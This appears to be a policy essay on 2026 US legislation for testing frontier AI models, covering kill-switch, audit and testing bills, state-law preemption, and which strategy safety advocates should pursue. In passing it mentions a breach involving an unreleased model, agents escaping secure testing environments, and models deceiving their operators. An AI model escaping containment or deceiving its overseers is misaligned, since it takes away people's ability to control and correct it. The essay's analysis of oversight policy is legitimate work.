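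Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on the same day. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after an incident. Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and excludes incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it. The FRONTIER Act, though written mostly before the breach, covers it better because it would also require developers to report losing control of a model they use internally.

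### The White House chooses self-regulation

President Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax", and on September 15 House Speaker Mike Johnson said of AI companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate" (Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026)). On September 29, Trump and several technology executives signed a voluntary accord at the White House, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and sets out steps for doing so. When asked why the public should trust the executives to regulate themselves, Trump said they were "outstanding people".

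The accord also contains a version of the incremental argument: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026). The concession is surprising from a president who said that day that he would "never stifle" the technology (Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives*). But it sets no date for deciding whether to codify the steps, doesn't define failure, and requires nobody to act if the companies fall short, so it isn't a backstop.

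Johnson came out of the meeting praising the industry's principles and declined to commit to legislation. He had taken the same position two weeks earlier, so the accord probably gave him a better argument for inaction without changing his mind. That makes his response weaker evidence of crowding out than it would otherwise be. When Ted Cruz blocked a testing bill on the Senate floor that day, he objected to the bill itself. He said he wanted federal standards to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws and thought the bill gave its new regulator too much power.

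### The bills that would require testing

The bill Cruz blocked was the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, by Democrats Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim (PYMNTS, *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*). It would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with enforceable technical standards. Developers would have to give the board access to each new frontier model at least 45 days before release. Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. The bill did not have a number yet, so he was probably trying more to put Republicans on record than to pass it. He has promised to keep pushing it (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026).

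Hawley and Blumenthal's older bill would bar companies from deploying an advanced system unless they took part in an Energy Department testing program. The department would then use the results to recommend permanent rules to Congress. This reverses the incremental sequence, since testing would be compulsory before the standards were written. Hawley has still described the bill as incremental, telling Roll Call in September that it was good the administration was already doing some testing "informally" and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it".

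That is the clearest statement by a sponsor that a testing mandate would build on the voluntary program. But it is weak evidence that the program led to the bill, because he made the remark a year after introducing the bill.

Sen. Maria Cantwell published a six-point AI safety framework on October 7. Under the framework, NIST would set standards for frontier models, and government and outside testers would check the models continuously. A committee aide suggested that officials with national-security expertise should test whether models can help with biological or nuclear weapons, while private testers could look for models that deceive their operators or escape from test environments. The framework is not a bill and leaves enforcement undecided, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

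In September, Gottheimer announced the American AI Security Act, his bill with Lawler for NSA reviews, and he introduced it on November 10. Developers would give the NSA the model itself and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans, MeriTalk reports. A substantial modification would require a new review, which would make it harder to pass off a powerful new model as an update. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House Intelligence Committee.

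| Proposal | Access | Test | Power to stop a model | Penalty | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Voluntary | By the institute | None | None | None |
| Great American AI Act draft | Required for private auditors | Private audit | Auditor's advice not binding | Up to $1 million a day | No state rules on AI development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced | Required for private verifiers | Private assessment of safeguards | Commerce secretary, in an emergency | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | Displaces state rules on frontier audits, transparency and incident reports |
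| Hawley–Blumenthal | Required | By the Energy Department | No deployment without taking part | At least $1 million a day | No preemption reported |
| AI Safety Board bill | Required 45 days before release | Against the board's standards | Board standards enforceable; details unclear | Not reported | No preemption reported |
| Cantwell framework | Required | Continuous, by government and private testers | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided; she opposes preemption by a weak federal standard |
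| American AI Security Act | Required before release | By the NSA, in 30 to 60 days | NSA, unless it misses its deadline | Not reported | Not reported |

### Why Cantwell moved to required testing

Of all legislators' records, Cantwell's seems the most likely to support the argument that voluntary testing leads to mandatory evaluation. In February, she praised a bill that would develop "voluntary standards for AI". By mid-September, she was calling for independent testing and "real safeguards" on the Senate floor, and three weeks later her framework made the testing compulsory.

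The summer's incidents are the most likely reason she changed her position. The framework names AI agents "escaping secure testing environments" and failures of the kind OpenAI had disclosed. There is little sign that the US institute's findings persuaded her, and it published hardly any in the months when her position changed.

She may also have changed her mind less than the two documents suggest. S. 3952 had two Republican sponsors and had to pass a Republican Senate, so its voluntary standards may have been the most she could get. By October she had a fair chance of chairing the Commerce Committee after the midterms, and because her framework had no co-sponsors, she could use it to state what she actually wanted. Trump's June order on voluntary testing also seems to have hardened her position. Just after he signed it, she said that "we were willing to talk" before then (Semafor's *AI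 lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*).

Her framework gives NIST a central role, so the institute's earlier work could improve the mandate she wants even if that work did not bring it about. The institute's experience would help in deciding which tests to run continuously and which to leave to outsiders.

### Most of the mandates pass over the institute

The two codifying bills focus on the institute but give it no power. The bills that require something of developers mostly assign the work to others: a new under secretary, a new board, the Energy Department or the NSA. Even Warner, who in July proposed a testing process led by NIST, turned to a new board in September.

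Gottheimer chose a security agency because, he argues, outside testing organizations lack the capacity and clearances to replace government reviews. This is a strong argument for choosing the NSA over a private auditor, but a weaker one for choosing it over the institute, which already works with other agencies on classified questions. Trahan has argued for keeping responsibility in the Commerce Department, "out in the open where the public can see it". But the institute has left some of its reports unpublished, which suggests that moving the work to Commerce doesn't guarantee openness.

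Committee jurisdiction may influence the choice of agency as much as these arguments do. The Science Committee, which oversees NIST, approved a bill about NIST. The Kill Switch Act, which empowers the Department of Homeland Security, is before the Homeland Security Committee. A legislator who wants a bill to advance has a reason to choose an agency that a friendly committee oversees.

Many legislators also seem to see NIST mainly as a writer of standards. Gottheimer, who wants the NSA to review models, has another bill that would have NIST write security standards for AI agents, according to Crowell & Moring. If Congress divides the work this way, the institute could influence a mandate through its methods without deciding whether a model may be sold. Separating the tester from the decision-maker has some advantages, but the clause in H.R. 9363 on regulatory use could then stop the institute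 from passing on what it learned.

### What states would give up

The main thing opponents of regulation could gain from a federal testing law is preemption of state AI laws. An executive order cannot displace state laws the way an act of Congress can. Trump's December 2025 order tried to discourage state AI laws by threatening to withhold federal funds, and his administration asked Congress the following March for a single national framework. In response, Schatz and five other Democratic senators introduced a bill to cancel the order (Maui Now's *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump's AI Moratorium* (2026)).

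Semafor reported that by June companies were impatient for a federal law because states were passing rules while Congress did nothing. OpenAI was asking for one that built on existing state measures and included mandatory model reviews. Laws in California, New York and Illinois therefore probably did more than voluntary testing to make large developers willing to accept a federal mandate.

The June draft would have barred state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Trahan's office listed a California law on disclosing training data among those the draft would displace. The FRONTIER Act is narrower. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. States could still regulate the companies that use AI, protect children and set conditions on their own purchases.

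The FRONTIER Act would replace state laws with binding federal duties, some of them stricter, whereas Carson feared that voluntary commitments would replace those laws. But many of the federal duties would start only a year after the act passed. If the bar on state rules applied at once, developers might face fewer obligations in the meantime. The 1966 car-safety act avoided such a gap by barring state standards only where a federal standard was already in effect.

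On November 19, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would displace only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors. According to Lau and colleagues, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might advance the bill without him. By late November, the revised text had not been published, and H.R. 9925 as introduced was still in committee.

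The revision protects states but would give Republicans, whose votes the bill needs, little reason to accept new federal duties, because a company operating nationwide would still have to meet the strictest state law. Lieu, who is writing his own testing and audit bill, also wants federal rules to be a minimum. Cruz does not, and he has been negotiating another bill with Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar. A September draft by Senate negotiators, probably of the same bill, would have let the government block unsafe models while overriding state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, expected a bipartisan Senate bill as early as mid-September, but Cruz was still working on his at the end of the month.

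### The votes in the new Congress

Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. Cantwell is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, where Cruz has decided which AI bills come up, and Lieu joins the leadership that sets the House agenda. Any bill not passed by January 3, 2027, expires with the old Congress, so sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Lieu wants a vote on the Kill Switch Act before then.

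Democrats' new majorities can pass a testing bill in the House without Republican votes, but ending a filibuster in the Senate takes 60 votes, so they need at least four Republicans there. Hawley is an obvious candidate because he has called for mandatory testing before release. Trump's statements in September make a veto a serious possibility. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House, including about 31 Republicans, and 67 in the Senate, including about 11 Republicans.

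A testing mandate will therefore probably become law only after another frightening incident or as part of a bill that Trump wants to sign. Supporters of chip export controls are already trying to attach their proposals to the annual defense bill. A short provision requiring access for government testers would fit into such a bill more easily than the full FRONTIER Act, with its licensed verifiers and unresolved dispute over state law.

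## What safety advocates should ask for first

Sponsors will have to reintroduce their AI bills in January 2027, so safety groups must decide again which kind to support. They have four main options:

1. Codify the voluntary institute now and seek compulsory testing later.
2. Refuse any federal testing law that lacks a mandate.
3. Pass a voluntary program with a dated trigger, which makes testing compulsory if developers don't cooperate.
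4. Pursue codification and a mandate at the same time, in separate bills.

### The best argument for each option

Writing the institute into law has the broadest support. The House bill passed committee 29 to 0, according to Modern Action, a site that summarizes legislation. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, Babin, a Republican, said the institute should perhaps get more money than even his colleagues' amendments proposed. A law would also make the institute harder to abolish. Transformer suggested in the summer that this period could be one of the last lulls before the government acts, which gives advocates a reason to prepare now.

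Some of that support was easy to give, because the bills require nothing of the trade groups' members. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) endorsed the House bill, and CCIA (2026), another tech trade group, endorsed the Senate's Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 3952). A legal basis also doesn't guarantee that a government body will be active. Congress required the government to set up a National AI Advisory Committee, but when senators introduced S. 3952 in February 2026, the committee hadn't held a public meeting since Trump took office, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed*.

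People who would refuse anything less than a mandate fear that officials will treat a voluntary body as sufficient, as NHTSA did when it rejected a petition for a braking rule in 2017. Public Citizen, one of the three groups behind that petition, signed a letter in September 2026 demanding binding AI standards. But few groups seem to reject every step short of a mandate. Gottheimer argues that voluntary testing cannot replace compulsory reviews, which is different from opposing a stronger institute. If advocates refuse a voluntary body and no mandate passes, the institute stays as fragile as it is now.

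A trigger that makes testing mandatory only if developers don't cooperate would let people who trust the companies' promises to cooperate and people who doubt them support the same bill. If the companies broke those promises, the skeptics would get a mandate without having to win another vote. No major advocacy group seems to have made this its main demand, perhaps because negotiators could easily set conditions that would never be met.

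Several of the main participants have pursued both codification and a mandate. Cantwell sponsored S. 3952 and then published her framework for required testing, while Obernolte sponsored both the House codifying bill and the FRONTIER Act. Pursuing both protects them if they misjudge which one can pass. The drawback depends on how much the bills compete for the same votes and legislative time.

### Developers, opponents and supporters of a ban

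OpenAI has also urged policymakers to give the institute more money and support, the Associated Press reports. On September 9, it called for mandatory national safety requirements, citing concern that AI could speed up its own development, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*.

Anthropic has written its own bill and shared it privately with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes an early draft that would require the largest developers to test their models, report serious incidents and undergo regular reviews by registered outside evaluators. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Only dangers from bioweapons, hacking or a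 loss of control over the model would count. The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could suspend the model.

Anthropic's draft would probably rule out another sudden order like the one the company received in June, so the company has an obvious interest in it. The draft would also override some state laws. But it would make testing mandatory for the largest developers, which can now decline it.

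Some people oppose even voluntary testing because they expect it to become mandatory. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at the lobbying firm BGR Group and a former counsel to Vice President Vance, warned of this after the June order. Trump had rejected an earlier draft of the order hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns. Some industry officials had wanted to cut that draft's preview period from 90 days to 14. In 2024, a few Senate Republicans, including Ted Cruz, pushed back against the earlier version of S. 3952, according to Axios.

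Their fear has some basis, since NHTSA turned its voluntary braking tests into a binding rule. Advocates of building the institute first give these opponents more reason to vote against it when they openly describe it as a step toward a mandate. Sponsors have responded by writing into their bills that the institute gets no new power.

Other opponents object mainly to making testing mandatory. Trump said in September that the government already had adequate tools under existing authorities, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

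Supporters of a ban think testing is not enough. A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement called for a ban on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely.

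Advocates who want a ban can also support smaller steps. The Future of Life Institute signed the September letter, and so did Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt. The Sanders–Casar bill also involves building first, but it would stop advanced development while the government built its agency. Stopping development would remove most of the danger of waiting, but it makes the bill much harder to pass.

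### Did the safety groups change their minds?

The letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), went to Senate leaders on September 16 with the signatures of 20 organizations and five individuals. They asked for three things:

- The government, and not AI companies, should set binding safety standards.
- Independent evaluations should be mandatory, including before a company uses a model internally.
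- Federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed.

Two of the signatories, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Alliance for Secure AI, had endorsed S. 3952 in February, when it offered only voluntary standards and testing. They might have changed their minds over the summer, or they might have wanted both from the start and asked for the easier one first.

Parts of the record are consistent with a step-by-step approach. ARI had campaigned for codification since at least October 2024, when it and ITI led a coalition of more than 60 companies, universities and nonprofits, according to Longterm Wiki's *Americans for Responsible Innovation*. The September letter calls the leading companies' voluntary commitments a step forward but says they will "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to", which doesn't reject ARI's earlier work. The signatories were setting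 a minimum for the broad AI framework that senators were negotiating, which is compatible with supporting a narrower bill on the institute.

But neither group announced a plan for compulsory testing in its February endorsement. In *Future of AI Innovation* (2026), a collection of supporters' statements from Senator Todd Young's office, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI urged Congress to pass the bill and "follow it up" with a law on AI's effects on workers and families. ARI's president, Brad Carson, praised partnerships and research. People often tailor such statements to please a bill's sponsors, so the omission is only weak evidence that the groups weren't planning to ask for a mandate.

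Both groups' opposition to the Obernolte–Trahan draft in June is more revealing. The draft contained mandatory audits, and Steinhauser praised its attention to catastrophic risk, but both groups opposed it because it would override state laws. Carson called that a "generational mistake", Roll Call reported, and ARI ran advertisements in Trahan's home state. So these groups turned down a mandatory bill because it preempted state laws, yet accepted a voluntary bill that didn't. They seem to have cared about state law throughout, and to have added a demand after the summer's incidents while keeping the earlier one.

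### A simple rule for choosing

One way to compare the strategies is to multiply the chance of getting a mandate by the share of harm that the mandate would prevent. With invented numbers:

- **Building first:** a 30% chance of a mandate that prevents 60% of the harm gives 0.30 × 0.6 = 0.18.
- **Pressing now:** a 35% chance of a mandate that prevents 40% of the harm gives 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.14.

Building first comes out ahead because preparation makes the eventual mandate more effective, even though it also makes a mandate slightly less likely. The lead is fragile, since pressing now becomes the better choice if crowding out cuts the 30% chance of a mandate below about 23% (0.14 ÷ 0.6). The survey evidence suggests that voluntary programs have only a small effect on public opinion, but NHTSA's refusal shows that they can matter more to the officials who decide, so a drop of 7 points is quite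 possible.

The result depends just as much on how useful the preparation is. If preparation raised the share of harm prevented from 40% to only 45%, building first would score 0.135 and be the worse choice even without any crowding out. By the same rule, a ban that prevented 90% of the harm would need a 20% chance of passing to match building first.

This simple version ignores the harm done while everyone waits. Suppose the harm would come evenly over *T* years and a mandate takes effect after *t* years. If *p* is the chance of a mandate and *s* is the share of later harm it prevents, the score becomes:

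*p* × *s* × (1 − *t* ÷ *T*)

Suppose also that building first leads to a mandate in four years and pressing now leads to one in two.

| Years over which the harm comes | Building first | Pressing now |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.144 | 0.126 |
| 10 | 0.108 | 0.112 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.070 |

The two strategies do equally well over 11 years. Over a shorter period, pressing now is better, because more of the harm comes before the slower mandate can prevent it. Some people inside the industry expect danger well within that time. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, said the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%. If the timetable Coxon described is right, a mandate that arrives in four years may be useless, however well designed.

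The danger probably isn't spread evenly over the period, and neither man claimed it was. Later models will be more capable, so more of the harm may come toward the end, in which case waiting would do less damage than the table shows. On the other hand, Congress could pass a weak mandate now and let a regulator improve it, as it did with car standards in 1966, and the 40% would then rise over time. Voluntary testing also prevents some harm in the meantime, but the institute would probably keep testing under either strategy, so only the improvement from extra money and legal protection counts in favor of building first.

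### Do the strategies really compete?

The rule assumes that advocates have to choose, and they might, because Congress passes few bills. Supporters of the 2024 version of S. 3952 hoped to attach it to a must-pass bill, but it didn't get into that year's defense bill. In November 2026, members of Congress were trying to add provisions from four chip-export bills to the next defense bill, according to Lau and colleagues. If there is room for only one short section on AI testing, a voluntary program could take the place of a mandate.

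The Senate is where advocates are most likely to have to choose between the two bills. The bills compete much less earlier in the process. The Science Committee can approve a bill on the institute without using the Energy and Commerce Committee's time, and a Democratic House could vote on both bills in 2027.

Preemption complicates the choice. Reuters reported that the bill Cruz was negotiating in September would override some state laws, but might also let the commerce secretary demand proof of reasonable precautions from developers and send government auditors to test their products. Cruz had resisted a purely voluntary bill two years earlier. This suggests that some Republicans care more about preemption than about whether testing is voluntary, so supporting codification may do little to win or lose their votes for a mandate.

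Safety groups would then have to decide whether to accept preemption in exchange for a mandate. In June, Steinhauser said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", which seems to leave room for a trade. The September letter leaves much less room for one. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected even to a temporary ban on state rules, telling a panel in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). At the same event, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center suggested that Congress match the strongest state protections, which would give companies a common standard without broadly overriding state law.

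Advocates are in a strong enough position to bargain hard. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). When preemption came up again in the defense bill, 280 state legislators, including 103 Republicans, signed a letter against it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *280 state lawmakers urge opposition to AI law preemption in the NDAA*).

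Passing the institute's bill separately could strengthen safety advocates' position, because sponsors could no longer offer it as a reward for accepting preemption. A letter to Senate leaders published by the advertising watchdog Check My Ads similarly praised the Obernolte–Trahan draft's proposal to give the institute authority to write rules on audits, and asked Congress to consider that proposal without the preemption clause.

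Finally, the wording of a codifying bill could put the strategies in conflict. Neither the Senate bill nor the House bill forbids a mandate, but both could make one less effective. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) gives the director of NIST no new enforcement authority, but leaves Congress free to add some later. Its confidentiality clause is a bigger problem, because only the company and the institute could see material that the company calls confidential. Other agencies could get combined data that doesn't identify its source. If a later law let the NSA or the commerce secretary stop a dangerous model, they might be unable to see the most important evidence from earlier voluntary tests. The House bill's limit on using such information for regulation could do more damage.

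### A first request for 2027

Advocates can ask for a law that requires developers to give a named office access to their models, which is a middle option between a purely voluntary institute and a full test that models must pass. Evaluations are not yet precise enough for a pass mark, but developers can already provide access. Waiting would therefore improve an access requirement much less than it would improve a pass mark, which weakens the main argument for building up voluntary testing before requiring anything. The law would also give the office a legal basis, and so achieve much of the purpose of codification.

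Safety groups should probably ask first for that duty and a requirement to publish the results. If Congress will pass only a codifying bill, the bill is still worth supporting as long as it leaves state laws alone and lets regulators see and use the institute's findings. The June version of the House bill doesn't meet the second condition, so advocates would have good reason to oppose it unless its sponsors changed that clause. A dated trigger would be most useful as a compromise if an immediate duty fell a few votes short in the Senate, because senators who trust the companies to cooperate would have little reason to expect the trigger ever to take effect.
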